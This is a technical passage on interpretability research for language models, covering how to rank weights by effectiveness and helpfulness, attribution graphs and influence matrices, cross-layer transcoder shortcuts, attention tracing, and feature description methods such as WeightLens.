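### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues use two measures. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities:

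effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to all the logits at one point in the text. Var_p is the variance of these contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability p, and E is the average over the text. Using probabilities makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, and neither does a moderate change to the logit of a token with almost no chance of coming next. For a weight w that acts on a single logit j, the formula becomes

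effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)],

where s is the activation of the source. For a token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, as in the ablation test of the toy model. For a weight to a single logit it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w·c],

where c is 1 if token j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The following example compares two weights at places where their source is present:

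| | Weight of 4 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target token | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| How often the target is correct | never | 20% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness | −0.0001 | +0.065 |

The larger weight is a hundred times less effective and slightly harmful. The formula also shows that a positive weight to a token that never comes next can't help, because the second term is then always zero and the first is the logarithm of a number no greater than 1.

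The weight from "IN" to "utions" is of this kind. It is harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness and found "T" first and "E" second, with the most effective weights all leading to plausible continuations in capital letters. "T" belongs at the top because it is more likely than "E" after "IN", even though it is wrong for ACETYLCHOLINE.

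For weights into a feature, the researchers recompute the feature's activation without the weight and trace the resulting change through to the logits. This matters when a negative weight keeps a feature switched off, because the gradient at that point is zero and the weight seems to do nothing. Recomputing the activation shows whether the feature would have switched on without the weight.

Effectiveness takes less computation to estimate than helpfulness, and Turner and colleagues estimated it for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens of text. They measured helpfulness only for selected weights. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a very large amount of text to tell whether it helps or hurts on average.

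### When the largest weights are the right ones

Large weights are not always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights go to the Chinese full stop and to tokens that begin the encoding of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights go to tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting these weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list, so someone who read only the raw weights would have understood this feature's effect on the output correctly.

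Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script, but these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

Turner and colleagues checked how common this is by measuring the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Sorting by raw size gave no such consistent gap. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a weight is helpful, but moderate effectiveness isn't.

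### A newline feature held in check by negative weights

The Chinese and French features show how weights act on the output, while a third feature shows how hard it can be to tell from the weights when a feature becomes active. This third feature responds strongly only to newline tokens, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations in languages such as Java and C#, and weakly to some other whitespace.

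The largest positive weights into the feature come from positions in the text, although the feature's behaviour would suggest a large positive weight from the newline token. The newline's weight is one of many weak positive ones, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. Read literally, the weights describe a feature that depends on where a token is in the text.

Position also reaches the feature through attention, because the heads carry information about the positions they attend to. Turner and colleagues recorded both inputs at every position in 271 texts and found that they almost exactly offset each other. A plot of one against the other had a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912, so their sum was roughly constant across positions. At most, the sum supplied about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

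The most helpful direct weights were the small positive one from the newline and the negative ones from other whitespace. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar tokens in code, such as "public" and ");", so they receive similar input through attention. The direct weights then determine which of them can activate the feature.

For example, suppose the feature activates when its input reaches 5, and attention supplies 6 inside a block of code. A newline with a direct weight of +0.3 brings the total to 6.3, so the feature activates. A space with a direct weight of −3 brings the total to 3, so the feature stays off. In ordinary prose, attention might supply only 1, so even a newline wouldn't activate the feature. The attention path indicates that the text is code, and the negative direct weights exclude the wrong tokens.

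Effectiveness helps draw attention to the negative weights, but it doesn't show that the position inputs offset each other. The researchers found that only by comparing the two paths. Position weights also score low for a reason unrelated to this offsetting, because each position occurs only once in a text of 1,024 tokens and its weight therefore affects few predictions. Because effectiveness tests one weight at a time, it has the weakness that Arora and colleagues describe. Removing a position's direct weight leaves the opposing input from attention in place, so the weight can seem to matter even if the two together do almost nothing.

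### Removing the ineffective weights

If most virtual weights are interference, we should be able to delete them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues removed weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats per token. Loss in nats is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
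|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average, and an increase of 0.070 nats means it falls by about 7%. Removing weights in order of raw size instead gave a much higher loss at every level of pruning. Within the individual families, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits.

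Even with 85% of its weights removed, the model is still far too large to read, because it has 17 times as many weights as the original has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original, the model performed much worse.

A better measure might not remove many more weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% means little by itself, since about half the weights would come out positive by chance if none mattered. But tens of percent of the weights still qualified when the researchers counted only those whose helpfulness was reliably above zero.

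Most of these helpful weights help very little. The most helpful 2.43% of all weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Keeping 2.43% would leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. How well such a model would work is also uncertain, because the weights' combined effect may differ from the sum of their effects measured one at a time. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, which describes a method for learning, during training, which connections to keep, notes that many weak connections can together have a large effect on a feature.

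In the sample, the harmful weights' total effect on the loss was about one thirteenth of the helpful weights' total. Interference in this model is therefore a bigger problem for reading the weights than for making predictions.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of nodes is the main obstacle to a smaller model. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words all raise the scores of 1,000 tokens that begin words by the same amount. This takes a million useful weights if each token is a node, but if each group is a node, it takes one weight between the groups and 2,000 to record which tokens belong to them. Better nodes could shorten the description without removing anything the model uses. The transcoder could also be improved, since some of its features respond to several unrelated things.

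### What adding up paths can repair

The examples combine two problems with direct weights. In interference, a weight has no useful function. In competition, a weight's effect depends on what other paths contribute to the same target or to rival targets.

Adding up paths can correct for competition. In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, the three paths sum exactly to the model's logits, so the sum ranks "E" first. For the newline feature, adding the direct and attention inputs from position shows that they offset each other. Both sums apply only to particular texts, because they depend on where the heads attend and which features are active. Turner and colleagues expect competition to remain a problem even if someone finds nodes that allow nearly all interference to be removed.

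Interference is different because an interference weight contributes to the sum like any other weight. The total for "utions" can show that other paths keep the token's score low, but not that the weight from "IN" is useless. Showing that requires checking the training text, where "utions" never follows "IN", or measuring the loss.

Adding up fixed weights over longer paths can make interference worse. Suppose a source and a target have no real connection but are linked through 100 intermediate features by interference weights of size 0.2 on each hop. If the signs are random, the sum over all 100 paths has a typical size of 0.2 × 0.2 × √100 = 0.4, twice that of a single interference weight. If only two intermediate features are active on a given text, the sum over their paths has a typical size of 0.2 × 0.2 × √2, or about 0.06. Counting only the active features removes most of this noise,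 but the result then holds only for that text. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs of single prompts.

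## Attribution graphs in larger language models: direct edges against summed paths

An attribution graph includes only the features that are active on one prompt, so it excludes weights between features that never occur together. *Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025, builds such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. In its tests, summed paths predicted the effects of ablations better than direct edges did. However, the sums ignore signs, and the paths run through a substitute for the model that can omit steps the model takes.

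### How a graph for one prompt is built

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary per-layer transcoder, but it contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate vector for each. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token. When this transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

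Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, describes the steps. The researchers add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's output as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and layer normalization's scaling factors at their values from the normal run. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold.

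The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from source s to target t is

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t,

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_s→t is the weight between the two nodes. This weight adds up every route from s to t that passes through no other feature, including routes through the frozen attention heads. For example, suppose s has activation 3 and acts on t with weight +0.5 through the residual stream. A head also carries its signal with strength −1 and an attention share of 0.4, which adds −0.4. The weight is then 0.1 and the edge is 0.3. An edge is therefore direct only in the sense that no other feature lies on the route, and it can itself hide routes that offset each other.

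A feature's incoming edges, plus constant terms, add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already built graphs this way with per-layer transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Their method splits each connection into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input.

The model completes one of the prompts, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" affect this output mostly through intermediate features that promote an A in the second position, then "DA", then "DAG", so their direct edges to the output would understate their role.

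### The indirect influence matrix

To measure a node's influence over all paths, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value. They then divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1. The matrix A holds these shares, with the receiving node in the row and the sending node in the column. The indirect influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

To find a closed form, let S = I + B. Multiplying S by A gives every term of S except the first, so A·S = S − I. Rearranging gives (I − A)·S = I, hence S = (I − A)⁻¹ and

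B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

This is the resolvent with γ = 1, without the zero-hop paths. The series has finitely many terms, as in any feedforward network, because no edge leads back to an earlier layer or token.

*SCAN* (2026) uses the same formula to choose which parts of a model to edit, and states it under the condition ‖A‖ < 1. A graph without loops doesn't need this condition. The condition can even fail here, because the rows of A add up to 1 for every node with inputs, so ‖A‖ is 1 if the norm used is the largest row sum, a standard choice.

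B can also be interpreted using a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends when it reaches a token or an error term, which have no inputs. A node's influence on the output is the probability that the walk visits it.

### A four-node example

Suppose a graph has two tokens X and Y, a feature F and an output L. X adds 3 to F and Y adds 1, so F has activation 4. F adds 4 to L, while X lowers L by 3 through its direct edge, leaving L at 1. The matrix A is:

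| to \ from | X | Y | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **F** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **L** | 3/7 | 0 | 4/7 | 0 |

The only two-hop paths go through F. They add 4/7 × 3/4 = 3/7 to X's influence and 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7 to Y's. No path has three hops, so B is complete after two terms. The last row of the next table shows how much of L would disappear if we removed the node and let F adjust.

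| | X | Y | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge to L | −3 | 0 | +4 |
| Influence on L | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Actual contribution to L | 0 | +1 | +4 |

Direct edges miss Y. Summing the paths finds Y but ranks X first, even though X's two effects cancel and removing X changes nothing. Setting negative edges to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative to taking absolute values, would still give X an influence of 0.75 and Y only 0.25.

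Dividing by the sum of the inputs' absolute values also discards their size. If a feature receives +100 and −99, its activation is 1 and each input gets a share of about one half. A 1% drop in the positive input would switch the feature off, but the shares don't show this.

Keeping the signs also causes problems, because dividing those two inputs by their actual sum would give shares of +100 and −99, and multiplying such numbers along a path soon produces enormous values. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports this problem in graphs that connect sentences instead of features. When the researchers allowed negative values and skipped the normalisation, the signs kept flipping and the influence of important prompt sentences disappeared. Shares between 0 and 1 are a practical choice because they prevent this, but they can hide real cancellation.

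Cancellation could be considerable. Oskin found that about a dozen earlier components account for 90% of the net input to a typical neuron, but many thousands are needed to reach 90% if signs are ignored. That result concerns neurons and attention channels, but sparse transcoder features might cancel less.

Grouping nodes can also hide cancellation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for an image generator, where one feature can be active at many positions in the image. They added up each feature's contributions over all positions before computing its influence, and noted that contributions of opposite sign can then cancel. This cancellation happens before they summed the paths, so an unsigned influence matrix can understate a feature's role as well as overstate it.

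### Direct edges and influence as predictors of ablation

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The size of the change correlated most strongly with the feature's influence on the output, less with its direct edge to the output and least with its activation.

This is good evidence for counting indirect paths in a language model, but the test can't show whether the sums have the right signs, because the measured change in probabilities is never negative and influence has no sign. The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed during their ablations, as they do in the graph, so any effect of a feature on where the model attends is missing from both the graph and the ablation results.

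Another limit comes from how the researchers ablate a feature. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, they choose a range of layers (they tried several), calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be without the feature's contribution, and hold those outputs fixed. Only layers after the range can react. If the range extended to the last layer, no indirect effect through MLPs would remain, so the advantage of influence over direct edges should depend on the range.

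They also tested whether influence predicts how one feature affects another. They ablated each feature over a short range of layers, recorded the relative change in later features, and compared the ranking by change with the ranking by influence. The average rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72. Some of this agreement is built in, because with frozen attention a direct edge describes the same linear effect that the ablation produces. They point out that the informative part is how a changed feature then acts on further features.

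Those further effects are harder to predict. In a separate test, the researchers made the same small change in the corrected substitute and in the original model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, the substitute became gradually less accurate about the direction of the change and much less accurate about its size. The researchers suspect that the frozen scaling factors cause the error in size. The evidence therefore supports a path that spans a few layers better than one that runs through the whole model, even if both have the same influence.

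Mazur and colleagues studied an image generator, using a graph to choose which features to change to correct a colour that the model habitually gives an object. With the same number of interventions, this worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that tend to be active together. This is some evidence that graphs help find places to intervene, but it doesn't compare direct edges with summed paths.

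### Shorter paths, and steps that disappear

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read by shortening their paths. The table compares them with per-layer transcoders on two prompts. The first, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", should be completed with "Denmark", and the second, "Examiner interviews are available via", with "telephone".

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from tokens to output (first prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
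| Completeness score (second prompt) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score (second prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to tokens without passing through an error term. This equals the probability that the backward walk ends at a token.

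Shorter paths raise the replacement score by themselves, so the large gap doesn't necessarily mean that cross-layer features are much more accurate. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, a two-hop path avoids them with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and a four-hop path with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The gap also depends on how the transcoders are trained. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best cross-layer version scored only 0.04 higher than the per-layer one on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness, over 100 prompts with an equal number of active features.

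The Copenhagen prompt shows why cross-layer features shorten paths. The per-layer graph contains a seven-hop path made only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so layer normalization shrinks information from earlier layers unless a later layer amplifies it again. A single cross-layer feature in layer 1 can provide all of this amplification, so one node replaces the whole chain.

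If the chain only repeats the same information, nothing of interest is lost. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing one another. The cross-layer graph doesn't contain the steps of this exchange, so adding up its paths can't recover them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents how the model works.

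*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network whose computation is known. The network has two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1), which detect whether a and b differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ, so the network fails if the link between the layers is removed.

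A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder turned a two-step computation into parallel one-step connections, whereas a per-layer transcoder kept both steps.

Training favours such shortcuts because a feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. The usual penalty grows with the combined length of all the feature's output vectors. Nine vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √9 = 3, whereas if they belonged to nine separate features, their lengths would add up to 9. The researchers suggest penalising each vector separately, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

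The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. A per-layer transcoder trained the same way had a similar number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, along with some memorised information. The cross-layer graph linked the output mainly to early features for individual tokens, which suggests pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features made "selling" more likely than "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence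 the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that the general features matter, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers accept that the cross-layer explanation could be correct for this prompt.

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder for a simple absolute-value network can match the network's outputs by a different mechanism. Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids this risk. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, with 10 to 100 nodes active per token, graphs of the most active neurons had replacement scores between those of two common types of transcoder.

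### Weights that apply to every prompt

An attribution graph must be recomputed for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also studied global weights, the virtual weights between cross-layer features. To find the weight from feature s to feature t, they add up the vectors that s writes to layers before t's, then take the dot product of that sum and the vector t uses to read.

Global weights cover only the route through the residual stream. They leave out routes through attention heads, and the strength of those routes changes with the text. One could compute a separate weight for each head, but it would be of little use unless one also knew which positions the head attends to and when. Chains of several heads would add many more weights.

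Interference is the other problem. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest global weights connect it to apparently unrelated features. The researchers examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest one in a million positive weights connected features that were never active together.

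To filter these out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = V · E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]

Here V is the global weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of source and target, and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to the target's activation. Made-up numbers show what this does to four different sources:

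| Source | V | Source's weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never occurs with the target | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Often activates the target | +0.5 | 4 | +2 |
| Very active almost everywhere | +0.05 | 60 | +3 |
| Switches the target off | −6 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the first source, which has the largest positive weight. For the game feature, ranking by TWERA also removes many unrelated connections and keeps sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

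The researchers found in practice that some extremely small weights get a high TWERA because their features are so often active together, as with the third source. The ranking then reflects the statistics of the text more than the weights. The fourth source is a worse case because it prevents the target from ever being active at the same time, so its TWERA is zero even though its effect is strong. Turner and colleagues avoided this in their one-layer model by recomputing the target's activation without the weight.

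Attribution graphs have a similar gap because they include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

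### Adding two-digit numbers

Global weights were much easier to read when the researchers restricted them to one task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and from another for numbers that end in 7 and 8.

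These connections belong to at least two parallel routes, which also appear in the attribution graph for 36 + 59. One set of features computes the last digit, 5. Others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, including one that responds to sums near 92. The model combines the last digit with these estimates to produce 95.

There is a mathematical reason why the model can't go straight from the two numbers to their sum. A feature's input before the threshold is a constant plus a contribution from each number. Suppose a feature should be active whenever the sum is 5. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together contain the same contributions as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so

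input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, and the feature will be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no set of direct weights from the numbers to a single feature could replace an intermediate step, such as the features for particular pairs of last digits.

The researchers checked the routes by reversing the activations of individual groups of features. When they reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the whole last-digit route weakened, but the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiment is better evidence that the routes are separate than it is for any exact rule behind the wrong answers.

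Addition is an unusually favourable case. The researchers could test every possible input, so they knew exactly when each feature was active. Selecting features by task also removed most of the features that never occur together. They looked at features on the equals sign, where attention has already collected the two numbers, so later steps can run through the residual stream alone.

### Explaining where the model attends

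Sums over paths with frozen attention leave out why a head attends to one token rather than another, and this was also true in the two-layer attention-only model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

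Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs in July 2025 to fill this gap. If one writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, the attention score, which compares two positions through W_QK, becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i·a_j · (f_iᵀ·W_QK·f_j) + terms for biases and errors

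Here f_i and a_i are the direction and activation of a feature at the current position, and f_j and a_j are the direction and activation of a feature at the earlier position. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

To connect these scores to the graph, the researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. This is impractical if an edge can span many layers. With 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses just five layers already has 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. They therefore gave up transcoders for this method and placed features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Each head's part of an edge is then

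a_s·a_t · (f_tᵀ·W_OV·f_s) · attention share.

The price is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only near the prompt in question.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, as the previous-token head does for an induction head in a small transformer. The researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in computing the relevant heads' attention scores. The model then stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate.

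In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important edges start from similar features on "banana", but different heads carry them, which the edges alone don't show. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The fixed weights hint at the two roles, since the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the first group and negative for the second.

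Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains attention scores rather than the share of attention each token receives. A head can attend to a token because that token's score is high or because all the other scores are low, and finding the second cause still requires manual inspection. Error terms also prevented them from tracing how the model identifies a correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

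Several groups have since tried to make attention easier to include in attribution graphs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention layers that is roughly analogous to a transcoder for an MLP. The research group OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that the website Neuronpedia can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with attention features as nodes. Each attention feature comes with a list of the feature pairs that most affect where it attends.

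*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead traces credit from the output back through the query, key and value of each head. It keeps the signs, so a token that lowers the predicted score gets a negative total. An influence matrix of absolute values doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the score.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also describes a way to change the model itself, by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. On ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. Each edge combines fewer paths, which leaves less room for them to cancel, but the graph describes the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

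## Where direct weights can be read: single-token features and sparse models

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but some features respond to the same few tokens in almost any text. For those features, the weights alone are often enough to identify the right tokens. Weights are also easier to read in models trained to have very few of them. These two cases are the strongest evidence for reading direct weights in language models, although in both, the researchers also ran the model to check their readings of the weights.

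### Describing features from their weights

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) present WeightLens, which describes a transcoder feature by listing tokens that activate it. Most automated methods collect texts in which a feature is active and ask a language model to summarise them. WeightLens needs neither the texts nor the second model. It goes through the layers in order and takes three steps for each feature:

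1. Multiply the embedding of every token by the vector that the feature reads with, which gives the direct weight from each token to the feature. Keep the outliers, meaning weights more than 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. Compute the weights from all features in earlier layers to this one. Keep the outliers, this time beyond 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens from those features' descriptions to the list.
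3. Run the model on each listed token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

One can also add the tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but the method has no way to check those.

WeightLens already follows paths of more than one hop when a feature inherits tokens from earlier features. If the token "all" activates feature F, F has a strong weight to G, and G has a strong weight to H, then H can inherit "all" through a three-hop path. Unlike the resolvent, WeightLens doesn't multiply the weights along such a path or add up different paths. It passes a token on only if the token also activates the next feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that noise would build up from layer to layer without this check.

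WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone, because the check uses activations. A rough calculation shows how much the method depends on this check. The transcoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features per layer. If the weights between features followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in each earlier layer would exceed the upper threshold by chance. A feature in layer 20 would then have about 440 positive outliers even if none of the connections were meaningful.

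A feature in that layer shows why both the longer paths and the check matter. It responds to variants of the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens activates it, so the weights look like the interference weights in the one-layer model. The feature has a very strong weight from a feature in layer 18, whose largest weights come from "All", "all" and "ALL". This two-hop path correctly links the feature to variants of "all".

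The token "all" does have a direct connection to the layer-20 feature, but in the raw weights it ranks below tokens unrelated to the feature. In an attribution graph for "The team completed all", the token contributed 8.91 to the layer-20 feature, slightly more than the 8.03 from the layer-18 feature.

### How many features it describes, and how well

WeightLens found at least one token that passed the check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share was high in early layers and dropped in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the rotary position embeddings in the two newer models cause the drop.

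They then used a language model to help score the descriptions for Gemma-2-2B, on about 250 features per layer. The comparison included the descriptions on Neuronpedia and those from MaxAct*, which summarises the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The table shows the published scores averaged over the ten layers tested.

| | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: can a language model use the description to write text that activates the feature? | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
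| Responsiveness: is the feature more active on text that fits the description? | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: is it active only on such text? | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: does changing the feature change the output as described? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The tokens that WeightLens lists are usually right, as the clarity scores show, but the lists are often incomplete, which lowers purity. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to the word "receptor" and to Python code that draws plots. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" has a strong weight to the layer-3 feature, which is a useful clue to the plotting code. But those words don't activate the layer-3 feature by themselves, so the single-token check removes them and leaves only "receptor".

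The comparison probably also favours WeightLens, because the method can be scored only on features it has described. Neuronpedia's clarity in layer 12 was 0.28 in this test but 0.14 in another test by the same researchers, which suggests that the first set of features was easier to describe. The researchers also report that methods based on activations do poorly on the features where WeightLens fails. These features are the majority in two of the three models.

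### Features that depend on context

For these features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second method, CircuitLens, which starts from activations. It samples 100 texts that activate a feature and computes how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head. It hides the tokens that contributed little, groups the texts by the heads and earlier features involved, and has a language model describe each group.

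One feature in layer 12 is active on words with no obvious common meaning. The tokens that act on it through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests it responds to definite references. A list of single tokens could not describe this feature, because the same word activates it in one sentence and not in another. A feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and some verbs, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of".

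On the same 2.3 billion tokens of text, CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct*. With about a hundredth of the text, CircuitLens also scored 0.43, and adding the tokens from WeightLens raised this to 0.51. Reading the weights can therefore make up for some missing data, even in a method that depends on context.

### Training a model with few weights

WeightLens searches for meaningful connections among many meaningless ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models in which most connections don't exist. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Unlike an L1 penalty, which shrinks the weights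 in the recurrent networks, this rule fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance.

The rule keeps the largest weights, but rescaling can change a weight's size without changing what the network computes. This is less of a problem here than when someone deletes weights from a finished model, because the network can adapt to the rule during training. A zeroed weight can also return if a later update makes it large enough.

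Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. They kept one dense table, which links the current token directly to the next-token scores, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. They also limited activations so that about one in four is nonzero where the layers read and write.

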